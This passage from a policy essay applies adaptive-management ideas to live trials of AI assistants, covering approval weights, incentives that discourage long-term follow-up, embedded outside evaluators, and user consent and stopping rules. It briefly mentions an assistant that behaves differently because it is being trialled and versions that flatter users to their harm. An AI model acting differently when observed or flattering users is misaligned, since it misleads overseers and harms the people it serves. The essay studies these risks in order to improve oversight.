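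4. *Can someone list the possible choices?* Three approval weights are easy to list. An objective that includes a harm nobody has noticed will not be on the list.
5. *Can scientists model the response and identify the uncertainties that matter?* They can probably do this for next month's refunds. They have much less to go on for the effects of talking to an assistant every day for years, and they must also allow for an assistant that behaves differently because of the trial.
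6. *Can monitoring guide decisions, test predictions and measure progress?* The company records every conversation, but it would have to pay for long-term follow-up and keep the results out of the assistant's reward.
7. *Can later decisions change in response to what people learn?* OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Going back is commercially harder when users like the version that the trial found harmful.

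Johnson and Pine advise considering another method if the answer to any question is no. The company can probably answer yes to every question if it is choosing among a few weights and the parties have agreed on a measure, such as how many plans fail. If it is deciding what it means for users to be better off, the answer to the third question is no, and the answer to the fifth may be too.

Doremus would draw a similar line. Doremus thinks goals should come from outside the adaptive process, whereas advocates of double-loop learning want managers to reconsider them within it. The process involves frequent, technical meetings, which attract experts and people with a large stake while most of the public stays away. Doremus would still let experts revise the metrics that stand for the goals. In an AI company, the approval weight is such a metric, and the engineers are the right people to adjust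 it. But whether pleasing users is good in itself is a question about the goal, and being skilled at running trials gives the engineers no more right than anyone else to answer it.

### When experiments are cheap

AI companies offer a rough test of Walters's explanation. If a lack of resources were the main obstacle, companies that can randomise millions of users at little cost should be running the experiments that fisheries agencies did not. They run many experiments, but often on measures that are quick to collect and good for business. Meta tested three weights on heart reactions and measured how many hearts each produced. OpenAI gave a favourable live comparison of its GPT-4o update more weight than its testers' unease. Although data were easy to collect, these companies did not measure whether people were better off in the long run. A few cases can't settle the matter, but they fit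 Johnson and Pine's view that institutions learn what they have a reason to learn.

Suppose the company earns one tenth of whatever its users gain, and a proper follow-up would cost it the equivalent of 2 points. The trial at 0.8 is worth 9.2 points to users, so its benefits exceed its costs by 7.2. But the company would gain only 0.92 and pay 2, so it would not run the trial.

A company loses more by waiting when it has competitors. A rival that tests an update for two weeks can release it months before a company that follows its users for half a year. If a higher approval weight also raises ratings immediately, the company has a reason to adopt it regardless of what the follow-up would have found.

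Lee's point about disclosure applies here too. A careful trial might prove that a profitable version harms its users, which would leave the company with a record that a court or regulator could ask to see. A rule that punishes companies only for harms they have documented would therefore discourage them from running such trials.

### What outside reviewers could add

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders see more of their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

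OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements have some of the features that Doremus recommends for reviewing adaptive programmes. Doremus wants reviewers who are independent of the agency and have the support of its head. Doremus also wants them to stay for years, because managers take critics more seriously when they will have to face them again. An assessor with broad access could notice that a company had stopped a trial early or reported only its best measure.

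But access alone doesn't change what the company chooses to study. An assessor can examine the six-month follow-up only if someone has paid for it. Delays also matter more for a live system than for a fishery, since a company might replace a model several times before a report on it appears. Assessors would be more useful for correcting objectives if their agreed scope included the design of live trials and the company had to say in advance which results would make it change its plans.

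### Who bears the cost, and who agrees to it

The people who bear the burden of a trial are often not the ones who benefit from it. Lee notes that conservation programmes usually change how local people earn their living, and that in developing countries these people are often vulnerable and poorly represented. In a trial of an AI assistant, current users bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to later users.

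Measured by expected welfare, a trial that is good for users as a group can be bad for many of the people in it. In the example, a period at 0.8 lowers each user's expected welfare by 1.6 points, and what is learned from it raises expected welfare by 1.2 points in every later period. A user who leaves right after the trial loses 1.6 points, one who stays for one more period loses 0.4, and only those who stay for at least two more gain overall.

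Random assignment can spread the burden more fairly. If testing one fifth of users is enough to reveal the answer, each user's expected loss before the draw is 0.32, and anyone who stays for at least one more period can expect to gain. The draw treats users alike only if everyone is in it. A company that ran all its trials on free accounts, or at the client firm least likely to complain, would put the whole burden on people with little power to object.

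Asking for consent would respect those who don't want to take the risk, but it can weaken the evidence. People who volunteer for an early version may be more enthusiastic or experienced than other users, and people who know they have the flattering version may discount its praise. The company could reduce both problems by asking a broad sample of users to join a trial without telling them which version they will get. It would have to describe the possible harms honestly and let participants leave at any time. It should also keep following those who leave, if they agree, because the new version may have served them worst.

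Doremus suggests medical trials as a model. Before a trial, researchers must show that what they expect to learn justifies the risks. During the trial, they must watch the results and stop if the balance of risk and benefit becomes unacceptable, including when the treatment proves so good that withholding it harms the comparison group. Doremus recommends that managers of natural resources set such limits in advance, so that the people affected can have their say before any results come in.

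Suppose 12% of users' plans normally fail, and the company agrees to stop if 80 or more of the first 500 plans in the trial group fail. This rule would stop the trial less than 1% of the time if the new weight makes no difference, and nearly nine times in ten if it raises the failure rate to 18%. Users or their representatives could reasonably ask for a lower limit and accept more false alarms. Without an agreed limit, the company would decide how much harm was too much after seeing how well the new version was selling.

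Johnson and Pine insist that interest groups in formal public programmes should only advise, because a clear decision-maker can be held to account. A public agency gets its authority from legislation, which citizens can try to change. An AI company's managers answer mainly to its owners, so a purely advisory role protects users less. An outside body with the power to stop a trial would protect users more, and it could also speak for people who never use the assistant but have to live with the plans it helps others carry out.
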